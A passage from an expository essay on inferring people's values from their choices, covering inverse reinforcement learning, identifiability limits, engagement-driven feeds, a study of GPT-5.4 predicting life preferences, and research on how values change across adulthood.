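$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total future reward from each situation if the person carries on as usual, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between situations under the person's usual behaviour, and $P_a$ contains those probabilities if they take action $a$ instead. The condition therefore means that departing from their usual behaviour for one step never increases their total future reward. A reward function that is zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, which is the simplest formal limit on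 the method.

The Bayesian form applies the exponential choice model to each action, but replaces the option's immediate value with its long-run value $Q$. This is the total discounted reward if the person takes the action and then acts as well as possible. After observing actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in situations $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the system computes

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta Q(s_i, a_i; R)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\beta Q(s_i, a; R)}}$$

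A choice can look like evidence against a value when the person is planning ahead to serve it. Suppose that one of Mara's 20 shifts took away eight hours with her family but earned her time off in August, when she spent twelve hours with them. An assistant is testing the idea that she cares only about family time, valued at one unit per hour, with β at 0.5. If it considers only the Saturday, it compares 0 for the shift with 8 for going home, and gives her a 2% chance of taking the shift. If it includes August, discounted by a factor of 0.9, the shift is worth 10.8 and the chance rises to 80%, so her taking the shift is no longer strong evidence against the idea.

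This makes the inference computationally demanding, because the system has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note that this may mean solving thousands of them. Their method instead proposes long-run values first and then computes the rewards those values imply, which takes far less computation. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) reduces the work by assuming that people plan only a limited way ahead, which is also closer to how Mara makes decisions.

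An assistant that has to act can use the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) cites a 2007 proof by Ramachandran and Amir that this minimises the expected loss from acting on a wrong estimate. But the assistant should also keep the probabilities. If they are split between Mara wanting to leave and wanting to stay, it would do better to ask her than to act on a compromise.

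### False beliefs and temptation

The exponential model treats mistakes as random, and recent work such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on it. But many human mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system could predict this person's behaviour almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they value.

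Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. It allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, and a higher $k$ means more impatience. With $k$ at 1 and steps of one day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. If both sums are thirty days further off, the $100 counts as $3.23 and the $110 as $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. The model distinguishes naive planners, who don't foresee such changes of mind, from sophisticated planners, who do.

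The researchers illustrated this with a map of places to eat. A naive planner sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated planner takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The model was given three trips by one person, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and took the longer route to the café once. It estimated a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, since the detour makes little sense for someone who would rather have doughnuts. A version that didn't account for the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as a random error.

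This evidence is suggestive at best. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also inferred a preference for the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The traveller was invented and had no true preference, so these guesses were the only standard to check against. In a separate experiment, people who had already seen signs that the traveller liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation for a doughnut trip. People without this background more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference for one shop over another.

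A simpler approach is to keep the exponential model and lower β. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to people's behaviour improved the estimates even when people made systematic errors. But lowering β only makes the system less certain. In a plain choice between two options, the model always assigns a higher value to the one a person picks more often, however small β is. If Mara took most of the shifts, an assistant using this model could never conclude that she would rather be with her family, but one that allowed for temptation might. If she starts leaving work by the back door on Fridays to avoid the manager who hands out shifts, that may be better evidence of what she wants than the shifts she has accepted.

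### Engagement and considered preference

Online platforms face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they have detailed records of what users do but very little evidence of whether users are glad they did it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

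Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item in a feed, the considered self wants to continue with probability $q$. Until it has had enough, it gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item, while giving up $W$, the value of doing something else. Each item also appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$, and the user then moves on to the next item automatically, whether or not the considered self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ moreishness. For a user who visits the platform, the expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

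$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The following figures apply these formulas with $\bar v$ at 1.5 and $W$ at 1:

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Holds the considered self's interest longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 items | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 items | 1.5 |
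| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.71 | 0.80 | 7.5 items | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the session from five items to six, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which it has made. If it keeps increasing moreishness because engagement keeps rising, it ends up at the last row, where the user gains nothing from visiting, and any further increase makes them quit. The platform in this model aims only to benefit its users, but it fails because it assumes that people do what they want to do.

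The result depends on treating the considered self's preferences as the real ones, which is both a moral and a psychological judgement. A tired person may sometimes want an evening of aimless scrolling. Moreishness is also not always harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement and benefit can rise together, up to a point, if the more moreish items are also more valuable. Still, an assistant that measures its success by how long Mara talks to it should not assume that long conversations are good ones.

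### Revealed and stated preference

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report. The main argument for using revealed preferences is that real choices, unlike statements, require people to give something up. Choices can also show priorities that people are unwilling to admit or haven't noticed.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) explains why economists still can't rely on behaviour alone to estimate what people value. Researchers have tried to use the extra pay in dangerous jobs to estimate how much people value a longer life. But these jobs differ from safer ones in other ways, the people who take them aren't typical, and most people are bad at judging small changes in risk. Behaviour can also fail to reflect a person's values, as when someone who thinks life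 is priceless forgets to fasten a seatbelt.

Stated preferences avoid some of these problems, because a researcher can ask about options people have never had and change one feature at a time. But people may answer carelessly, because their answers have no consequences for them.

The best evidence for a profile of Mara's values is a choice she made between real alternatives, with a fair idea of the consequences, and still stands by later. Few clicks in a usage log meet that standard, and her own account deserves more weight than those that don't. If she says family comes first but keeps taking shifts, she may need the money, believe her parents are busy, or find it hard to refuse her manager. An assistant should consider these explanations before concluding that she values pay more.

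### GPT-5.4 and the typical American

Abdel Haq and colleagues tested whether a language model could make the same choices as people. They gave respondents pairs of short, invented biographies and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The biographies came from 28 templates covering work, family, friendships and death. They randomly varied income, age at death and year of birth, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. Their main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, was given the same pairs and answered both with and without reasoning first. The human results were not yet public, so it could not have learned them in training.

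GPT-5.4 was a better guide to a respondent's choice than another respondent was. The correlation between two respondents' choices on the same pair was 0.22, while the correlation between a respondent's choice and GPT-5.4's was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it used reasoning. One reason is that people are inconsistent. When respondents saw a pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. The researchers estimate that people answer as if at random 30% of the time, and that respondents' true preferences split 80 to 20 on an average pair. On these estimates, GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it used reasoning, with standard errors of about 12 points.

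The model's trade-offs were also similar to people's. The researchers divided the weight of each attribute by the weight of income, which gives its value in money. Random answers shrink both weights in the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't depend on how consistently people choose. If the hours and pay varied from one Saturday to the next, an assistant could use the same method to estimate how much pay would make up for Mara missing a day with her family, without knowing β. GPT-5.4's direct answers valued a longer life 44% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work 32% less, but neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning, it predicted choices better but was further from people on both trade-offs, valuing a longer life 126% more than they did.

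None of this means that the model knows what any particular person values, and Abdel Haq and colleagues say their study can't establish that. They estimate that if people answer at random 30% of the time, a system that knew someone's preferences perfectly would predict only 85% of their answers, because half of the random ones would match by luck. Under the same assumption, a system that knew only what the majority prefers would predict 71%.

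| Basis for predicting a respondent's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Another respondent's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 68% |
| Perfect knowledge of the majority's preference | 71% |
| The same respondent's choice about four weeks apart | 74% |
| Perfect knowledge of the respondent's own preference | 85% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.4 comes within about three points of 71%, the highest accuracy a system could reach by knowing only the majority's preference. To do better, it would have to know how a person differs from the majority. If Mara would rather have a short life near her family than a long one away from them, and most people wouldn't, a system that follows the majority will predict her choice wrongly every time, even though its average accuracy stays high.

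The researchers also tried telling GPT-5.4 about each respondent. Adding age, gender, marital status and number of children changed its agreement with respondents by a fraction of a percentage point. Adding their answers to eight questions about their attitudes, such as how important a long life was to them, raised agreement by about 1.5 points when the model answered directly and lowered it by just over a point when it reasoned first. The information changed many of the model's choices, but overall they came little closer to the respondents' own. Similarly, if an assistant changes its advice to Mara after learning that she is 24 and single, the new advice isn't necessarily better. Eight answers are much less information than months of conversation would provide, so a fuller profile might help more.

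## Why the same choices fit different values

Even an unlimited record of Mara's choices would fit more than one set of values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, and finds that both fields face this problem. Some of these ambiguities don't affect an assistant's advice, but others could lead it to recommend the opposite of what Mara wants.

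### Scale and constants

The mildest ambiguity is one of scale. In the example of Mara's Saturdays, a β of 1 with a difference in value of 1.386 fits her choices as well as a β of 2 with a difference of 0.693. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes the same trade-off between the size of the rewards and the amount of noise. Mara prefers family time either way, so an assistant advising her about next Saturday doesn't need to know which pair is right. An assistant planning a holiday for Mara and her brother would need to know if it were meant to give more weight to whoever cared more about the destination.

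Choices also don't reveal a constant added to every option's value. Mara's totals of 29 for the near job and 27 for the far one predict the same choice as totals of −1 and −3. An assistant that has only seen her choose between these two jobs can't tell whether she had two good offers or two bad ones.

Adding a constant to every reward can change behaviour, however, when people's choices affect how long the rewards continue. Suppose Mara can leave a ten-week evening class at any point, and the model includes no rewards after she leaves. If each week is worth 1 to her, she should stay to the end. Subtracting 2 from every week's reward makes each week worth −1, so she should leave at once. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* therefore treats constants as harmless only when researchers fix or otherwise control the length of the sequence.

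### Potential shaping

A more serious ambiguity concerns which step of a plan a person values. Suppose Mara's employer offers a course that would qualify her for a senior post. Here are two reward functions she might have:

| | Wants the post | Enjoys the course |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the course | −2 | 2.5 |
| Skipping the course | 0 | 0 |
| Taking the post, once qualified | 5 | 0 |
| Keeping her old job, once qualified | 0 | −5 |

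In the first column, Mara dislikes the course but takes it to get the post. In the second, she enjoys the course and doesn't care about the post, but would be disappointed to qualify and then stay in her old job. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the course is worth −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 in the first column and 2.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.5 in the second. Once she has qualified, the post is worth 5 more than the old job in both. If β is 1, both columns give a 92% chance that she takes the course and, once she has qualified, a 99% chance that she takes the post. Observing more of these choices could not show which column is right.

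The second column comes from the first by potential shaping. This gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to the next situation $s'$ to

$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the potential is 5 for being qualified and 0 otherwise, so the course gains 4.5 and both options that follow it lose 5. Each step takes away whatever the previous step added for reaching a situation. Over a complete plan, only the potential of the starting point remains, and that is the same for every plan Mara could choose.

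In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out how much this leaves unknown when people follow a close relative of the exponential choice model. For any long-run values we assign to a person's situations, exactly one reward function has those values and produces the observed behaviour. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent facts and $n$ unknowns remain. Mara's case has four rewards and two observed probabilities, which leaves two unknowns.

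Recent research has extended this result without removing the limit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choice probabilities depend only on differences between the values of the actions available in a situation, so raising the value of every action equally does not change them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the limit applies to much more general models, including those where situations and actions vary continuously.

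Researchers can still get a single answer by adding a normalisation, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes. For example, an assistant could assume that carrying on as before is always worth 0, which would select the first column. But Mara's choices give no evidence for this convention. If she would be disappointed to go back to her old job after qualifying, the assistant will have picked the wrong column.

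### When ambiguity is harmless

An assistant that only has to advise Mara about the course can use either column, since both lead to the advice to take it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into a general test. Any source of data leaves a set of reward functions indistinguishable. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every function in the set gives the same result for that purpose.

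They then worked out what various sources leave undetermined, even with unlimited data and a known β:

| Source of data | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| The behaviour of a perfect planner | Everything except which actions are best in each situation |
| The behaviour of someone who follows the exponential choice model | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides between its possible outcomes |
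| Noisy comparisons of complete sequences of events | Potential shaping that treats all starting points alike, and rewards for events that can't be reached |
| Noisy comparisons of sequences of any length | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Error-free comparisons of sequences of any length | At least the scale, and at most everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero, besides rewards for impossible events |

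Comparisons of sequences of any length reveal so much partly because they can compare a single event with nothing happening, which determines the constant. Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. If Mara chose her family every time, an assistant would learn only that she preferred them, but if she chose them 80% of the time, it could also learn by how much. This works only if her errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

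Knowing only the order of a person's preferences is not enough to work out what they should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Mara prefers the far job to the near one, and the near one to having no job. Values of 10, 9 and 0 fit this order, and so do 10, 1 and 0. If she has to turn down the near job for an even chance of getting the far one or no job, the gamble is worth 5 in both cases. She should take the near job if it is worth 9 and gamble if it is worth 1.

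The division of rewards between outcomes starts to matter when the odds change. Imagine that Mara has an even chance of getting a promotion if she applies. Success might be worth 6 to her and failure −2, or she might enjoy the process and value both outcomes at 2. Applying is worth 2 on average in either case, so she should apply if her best alternative is worth 1. If her chance of success then falls to a quarter, applying is worth 0 on average in the first case and still 2 in the second, so she should apply only in the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, for any average reward we choose there is a reward function that fits the old behaviour and gives the action that average. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome, as they surely do for a promotion.

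Inferred preferences are therefore more reliable in a familiar environment than in a new one. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. It recommended the kinds of routes that travellers were already choosing between, so many of these ambiguities would have made little difference. They also describe economists who used inferred preferences to predict the effects of cutting Denmark's very high new-car tax, which had hardly varied in the past. That prediction depends much more on finding the right preferences. An assistant that has watched Mara choose between jobs and must now advise her about having a child is in a similar position to these economists.

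Even the more modest aim of giving the right advice is sometimes unachievable. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies situations where several parties respond to one another, as in a negotiation. It looks for a reward function that leads to approximately the same best responses as the person's own, rather than for the exact function. The paper shows that observing a single fixed pair of strategies can be insufficient to find even this approximation.

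### Learning from two environments

Cao and colleagues also proved that a system can recover the reward function up to a constant if it observes choices under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. The choices can come from two people if they have the same reward function and the system knows their discount factors and how consistently they choose.

The two columns for Mara's course show why this helps. If she discounted the next step by a factor of 0.3 instead of 0.9, the course would be worth −2 + 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 in the first column, and she would take it 38% of the time. In the second column it would still be worth 2.5, and she would take it 92% of the time. A change of environment can also separate the two explanations. Suppose the employer stops recognising the course, so that taking it leaves Mara where she was. If she wanted the post, the course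 is now worth −2 and she will take it 12% of the time. If she enjoys the course for its own sake, she will still take it 92% of the time.

The two environments have to differ enough. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the first column predicts that Mara takes the course 92.4% and 92.1% of the time, while the second predicts 92.4% in both cases. It would take more than 20,000 decisions to distinguish the two columns reliably. Cao and colleagues warn that when the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward.

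One person working towards a deadline can sometimes provide enough variety. Mara has many later rewards to consider early on and few near the end, so her choices at different times help to separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues proved that these choices can also determine the reward function up to a constant, if there is enough variety in where her actions lead and the final reward is known.

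All of these methods require the reward function to stay the same between observations, and an assistant can't assume that over several years. Suppose Mara did enjoy the course at first, as in the second column. Two years later she has a baby and dislikes spending an evening away from home, so the course is worth −2 to her. At about the same time, her employer stops recognising the course. She now takes it 12% of the time, as the first column predicts for someone who only ever wanted the post. The assistant would conclude that she had always been ambitious and had never liked studying, and it couldn't discover the mistake from her choices.

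The assumption is easy to overlook in newer work. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) concerns reward models, which score the answers of language models. It proves that comparing data from different environments can separate the features of an answer that matter to the reward from those that merely accompany them. One condition is that the same features lead to the same rewards in every environment. If Mara wanted blunt advice at 24 and wants gentler advice at 30, her data would violate this condition. Allowing values to change creates further ambiguities, such as whether a difference between age groups reflects age or generation, whether a person's values changed or how consistently they act on them, and which moment's values should count.

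### Wrong models of behaviour

So far, we have assumed that the system has a correct model of how Mara's values lead to her choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of this kind will be completely right, so researchers need to know how much error they can tolerate. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced those errors. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong assumption about which options people had can be catastrophic. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model from data instead, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

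Impatience is a good example, because most methods assume that people discount the future by the same factor at every step. This is called exponential discounting, and it is the only kind that never leads people to change their minds merely because time has passed. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30, and an outcome $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+t)$ of its value. Before joining, the whole plan is worth

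$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. A naive planner joins but never exercises, while a sophisticated planner foresees this and doesn't join. Someone who sticks to their original plan joins and exercises. These three people have the same reward function but behave differently. The sophisticated planner behaves just like someone with no interest in fitness.

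An assistant might hope to solve this by learning exactly how Mara discounts. Skalse and Abate proved that this isn't enough if it wants to know what she would do with more patience. Suppose she weights the next step by a half and takes the course only 38% of the time. Here are two explanations, again with β at 1:

| | Wants the post but is impatient | Has no interest in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the course | −3 | −0.5 |
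| Taking the post, once qualified | 5 | 0 |
| Keeping her old job, once qualified | 0 | −5 |
| Value of the course with the next step weighted by 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value of the course with the next step weighted by 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

If skipping the course is worth 0, both explanations predict the same choices. But a more patient Mara would take the course under the first explanation and skip it under the second. Skalse and Abate found that nearly every environment has pairs of reward functions like this, unless the two ways of discounting give the same weight to the next step. This is a serious problem for any assistant that tries to serve people's considered preferences instead of their impulses. Even if the assistant models Mara's impatience perfectly, it may not be able to tell from her behaviour what she would choose without that impatience.

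### Rational, anti-rational or indifferent

The ambiguity is worst when the system doesn't know how Mara's values lead to her choices and tries to learn this from the choices as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Their proof concerns behaviour without randomness, but Mara's Saturdays show the same problem:

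| Explanation | Value of family minus value of a shift | How she chooses | Share of Saturdays with family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1.386 | β = 1 | 80% |
| Anti-rational | −1.386 | β = −1, so she tends to pick what she values less | 80% |
| Indifferent | 0 | By a fixed rule that sends her home four times in five | 80% |

An assistant that accepted the second explanation would try to help Mara by keeping her away from her family. Watching her in more situations wouldn't rule it out, because she could be anti-rational in those as well.

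Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway. To show how harmful it could be not to know the reward function, they cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that whatever a system does without that knowledge, some reward function makes its actions at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

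Scientists normally dismiss absurd theories that fit the data in favour of simpler ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether simplicity can rule out such explanations here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The indifferent explanation needs a program for Mara's behaviour and very little else. Every other explanation also has to produce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one, since it only adds two minus signs. These results hold in any programming language that can express such operations briefly. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't avoid the problem.

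In the last step of their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a reasonable explanation has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that centuries of effort have produced no simple method for separating people's goals from their mistakes.

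These reasons are weaker than the proofs. Mara's behaviour is complex, so a reasonable explanation could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce it. A program that described her goals and biases might be much shorter than one that listed what she does in every situation. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because the shortest way to write them would be to add something to the reasonable one. The reasoning behind the conjecture also seems to imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. The history of the universe fits the laws of physics, but it also fits a single law stating that precisely these events occur.

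This objection doesn't make simplicity reliable, however. Even if the reasonable explanation is the shortest, the anti-rational one is only a few symbols longer. Under a standard simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a gap of ten bits would make the anti-rational explanation about a thousand times less likely. But the gap depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose one. The shortest description of Mara's mind also might not divide into goals and planning at all. Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that simplicity can't be relied on to find her values, but they haven't shown that it would lead to an absurd answer.

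Their own solution is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the anti-rational explanation, and assuming that they care about something would rule out the indifferent one. Stranger mixtures would remain, such as a Mara who acts rationally on weekdays and follows an arbitrary rule at weekends, so a system needs more than these two assumptions. Evans and colleagues, for example, assumed that people may discount hyperbolically, which let their model treat eating a doughnut as a lapse.

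Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must already share many such assumptions, because they often agree about what somebody else wants. But people disagree about some of the questions these assumptions settle. If Mara keeps taking shifts when she is exhausted, one observer may think she can't say no, while another may think she is sensibly saving for a deposit. A developer who programs an assistant to favour one of these views is judging how Mara ought to live.

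Evidence about how people think can also help distinguish goals that lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice stays in, either because she wants to win his money or because she is attracted to him and wants him to win. She wants the money if she stays in after working out from her cards that she will probably win, but wants him to win if she stays in after judging from his manner that she will probably lose. To use this evidence, a system has to identify which of her thoughts are about the cards and which are about Bob, and doing that for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

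### Whether language removes the problem

Mara can tell the assistant what she was thinking, which Alice's opponent can't count on. Her words can settle questions that her choices leave open, and a single sentence could be more informative than years of observed choices. For example, "Both offers are awful" gives information about the constant, and "I hate the course but I want the post" distinguishes the two columns.

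But saying something is also an action, so to infer people's values from what they say, a system needs a model of why they say it. Suppose an assistant thinks Mara is as likely to value family above her career as the reverse, and then reads a message in which she tells her mother that family comes first. If the assistant assumes she would write this 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it weren't, its probability that she puts family first rises from 50% to 82%. If it instead assumes 95% and 85%, because she would want to reassure her mother either way, the same message raises the probability only to 53%.

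Mara may also be wrong about her own reasons. She might say that she takes shifts for the money when she really takes them because she finds it hard to refuse her manager. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. A system therefore can't simply accept her explanation of her behaviour. It still needs normative assumptions, such as that people mostly mean what they say and know roughly what they want. These are far more believable than the assumption that every choice is rational. They can also be tested in particular cases, for example by comparing what Mara says to her mother with what she says to a friend.

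Language also helps when values change. The method of Cao and colleagues needs choices from two environments, and Mara's values may shift before the second one arises. An assistant can instead ask her today whether she would take the course if her employer didn't recognise it. Her answer describes a second environment without the delay, so an event such as the birth of a baby can't change her values between the two observations. But her answer is only a prediction, and people can be poor judges of what they would do in situations they haven't faced. The assistant could check the prediction if the employer did stop recognising the course, but by then her values might have changed too.

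## How much people's values change over a lifetime

An assistant that learned Mara's values when she was 24 can still rely on them when she is 34 only if they have stayed roughly the same. To find out how common this is, psychologists ask the same people the same questions years apart. Some conclude that values are highly stable and others that values never stop changing, partly because they measure different kinds of change.

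### Three kinds of change

Mean-level change is a shift in the average importance of a value in a group. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at two times, which shows how far they keep their positions relative to one another. A person's own ordering of values can also change, as when security overtakes self-direction in Mara's list. Suppose that Mara and two friends rate three values from 1 to 6 at age 24 and again at 34:

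| | Security | Self-direction | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 3 → 4 | 3.5 → 3.5 | 1 → 3 |
| Tom | 4 → 5 | 4.5 → 4.5 | 2 → 2 |
| Aisha | 5 → 6 | 5.5 → 5.5 | 3 → 1 |
| Average | 4 → 5 | 4.5 → 4.5 | 2 → 2 |
| Correlation between the two ages | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Security rises by one point for everyone, so its mean-level change is large, but its rank-order stability is perfect because the friends keep their positions. A researcher who looked only at the correlations for security and self-direction would see no change, even though security has overtaken self-direction for all three friends. The average for achievement stays the same, but Mara and Aisha swap places. Achievement still comes last among each friend's own values at both ages.

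Measurement error in a questionnaire also makes values look less stable than they are. If a scale is equally reliable both times and its errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the reliability. The PVQ-RR has an average reliability of .72, so people whose values hadn't changed would show a correlation of about .72. An observed correlation of .56 would mean a true correlation of about .78.

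### From fifteen to forty-five

Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, gave the PVQ-RR values questionnaire to 465 high-school students, three-quarters of them boys, four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Over the three years, rank-order correlations ranged from .30 for self-direction of action to .56 for conformity to rules. Each student's whole profile of nineteen values had an average correlation of .66 with the same student's later profile. Part of that agreement comes from priorities that most teenagers share. The correlation was .45 for the part of the profile that set a student apart from the others.

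The longest studies of adults come from Germany. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed a representative survey of the public that ran from 1990 to 2016, and a study of peace activists that ran from 1999 to 2017. The public sample has 19,566 sets of answers from 7,833 people, only 22% of whom gave answers spanning the whole period. The activist sample has 242 people, most of them highly educated. Dividing each change in the average rating by the standard deviation in the first survey makes the two samples easier to compare:

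| Wider group of values | Public without a degree, about 21 to 45 | Public with a degree, about 21 to 45 | Activists, about 28 to 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | −0.73 | −0.73 | 0.00 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.73 | −0.48 | −0.15 |
| Conservation | +0.56 | +0.63 | +0.38 |
| Self-transcendence | +0.31 | +0.31 | +0.19 |

These changes were moderate and spread over about two decades. In the public sample, most happened between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. The activists' openness to change fell during their thirties and then returned to its original level.

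The public survey had no questions about tradition or obedience, so the researchers measured conservation using its questions about the importance of having children and of a happy relationship. Much of the rise could come from people starting families and valuing them, rather than growing attached to custom. But the activists' ratings of social order, politeness and respect for tradition also rose.

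How people rank relative to one another on each value also becomes more stable as they get older. In the public sample, correlations between scores two years apart ranged from .35 to .55 for people in their early twenties. For people in their forties, the correlations ranged from .56 to .72, even though the scores were four years apart.

Smallenbroek and colleagues also report that roughly half of the variation in ratings was within people rather than between them. This within-person variation includes measurement error and passing moods, so it overstates how much people's values change. Individual trends over the years accounted for only about 3% to 10% of the total variation.

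### Disagreement about change after forty

The oldest German participants were in their early fifties when the study ended, so evidence about later life has to come from other studies. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) studied 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019. Its survey covered all of Schwartz's ten values except power, security and tradition. On average, universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. At those rates, a value would change by at most about a fifth of a standard deviation in ten years.

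In New Zealand, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years. Positions relative to other people were highly stable, except on conservation among women, where stability peaked at age 50 and then declined. Smallenbroek and Stanciu summarise how the participants' own ratings moved, and these trends differ from the European ones:

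| Study | Conservation after 40 | Openness to change after 40 | Self-transcendence after 40 | Self-enhancement after 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German activists | Keeps rising | Recovers from a dip | Keeps rising | Keeps falling |
| German public | Levels off, then starts to fall | Levels off | Levels off | Keeps falling |
| Dutch panel | Conformity starts to fall | Stimulation stops falling | Universalism rises, benevolence starts to fall | Achievement stops falling |
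| New Zealand | Falls, faster with age | Falls, but more slowly than before 40 | Falls, especially after 65 | Falls, faster with age |

An assistant that relied on the data from the German activists would predict that Mara will care more about tradition and order in her late forties, while one that relied on the New Zealand data would predict that she will care less.

Some of this disagreement may come from measurement, since the studies asked different questions and the Dutch results use centred scores. Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report raw ratings, which look quite different. Among men of average age, the rating of universalism barely changed, while ratings of the other six values all fell. On that evidence, universalism rose only relative to the other six. People may care a little less about most things as they age, or they may give lower ratings when they answer the same survey again.

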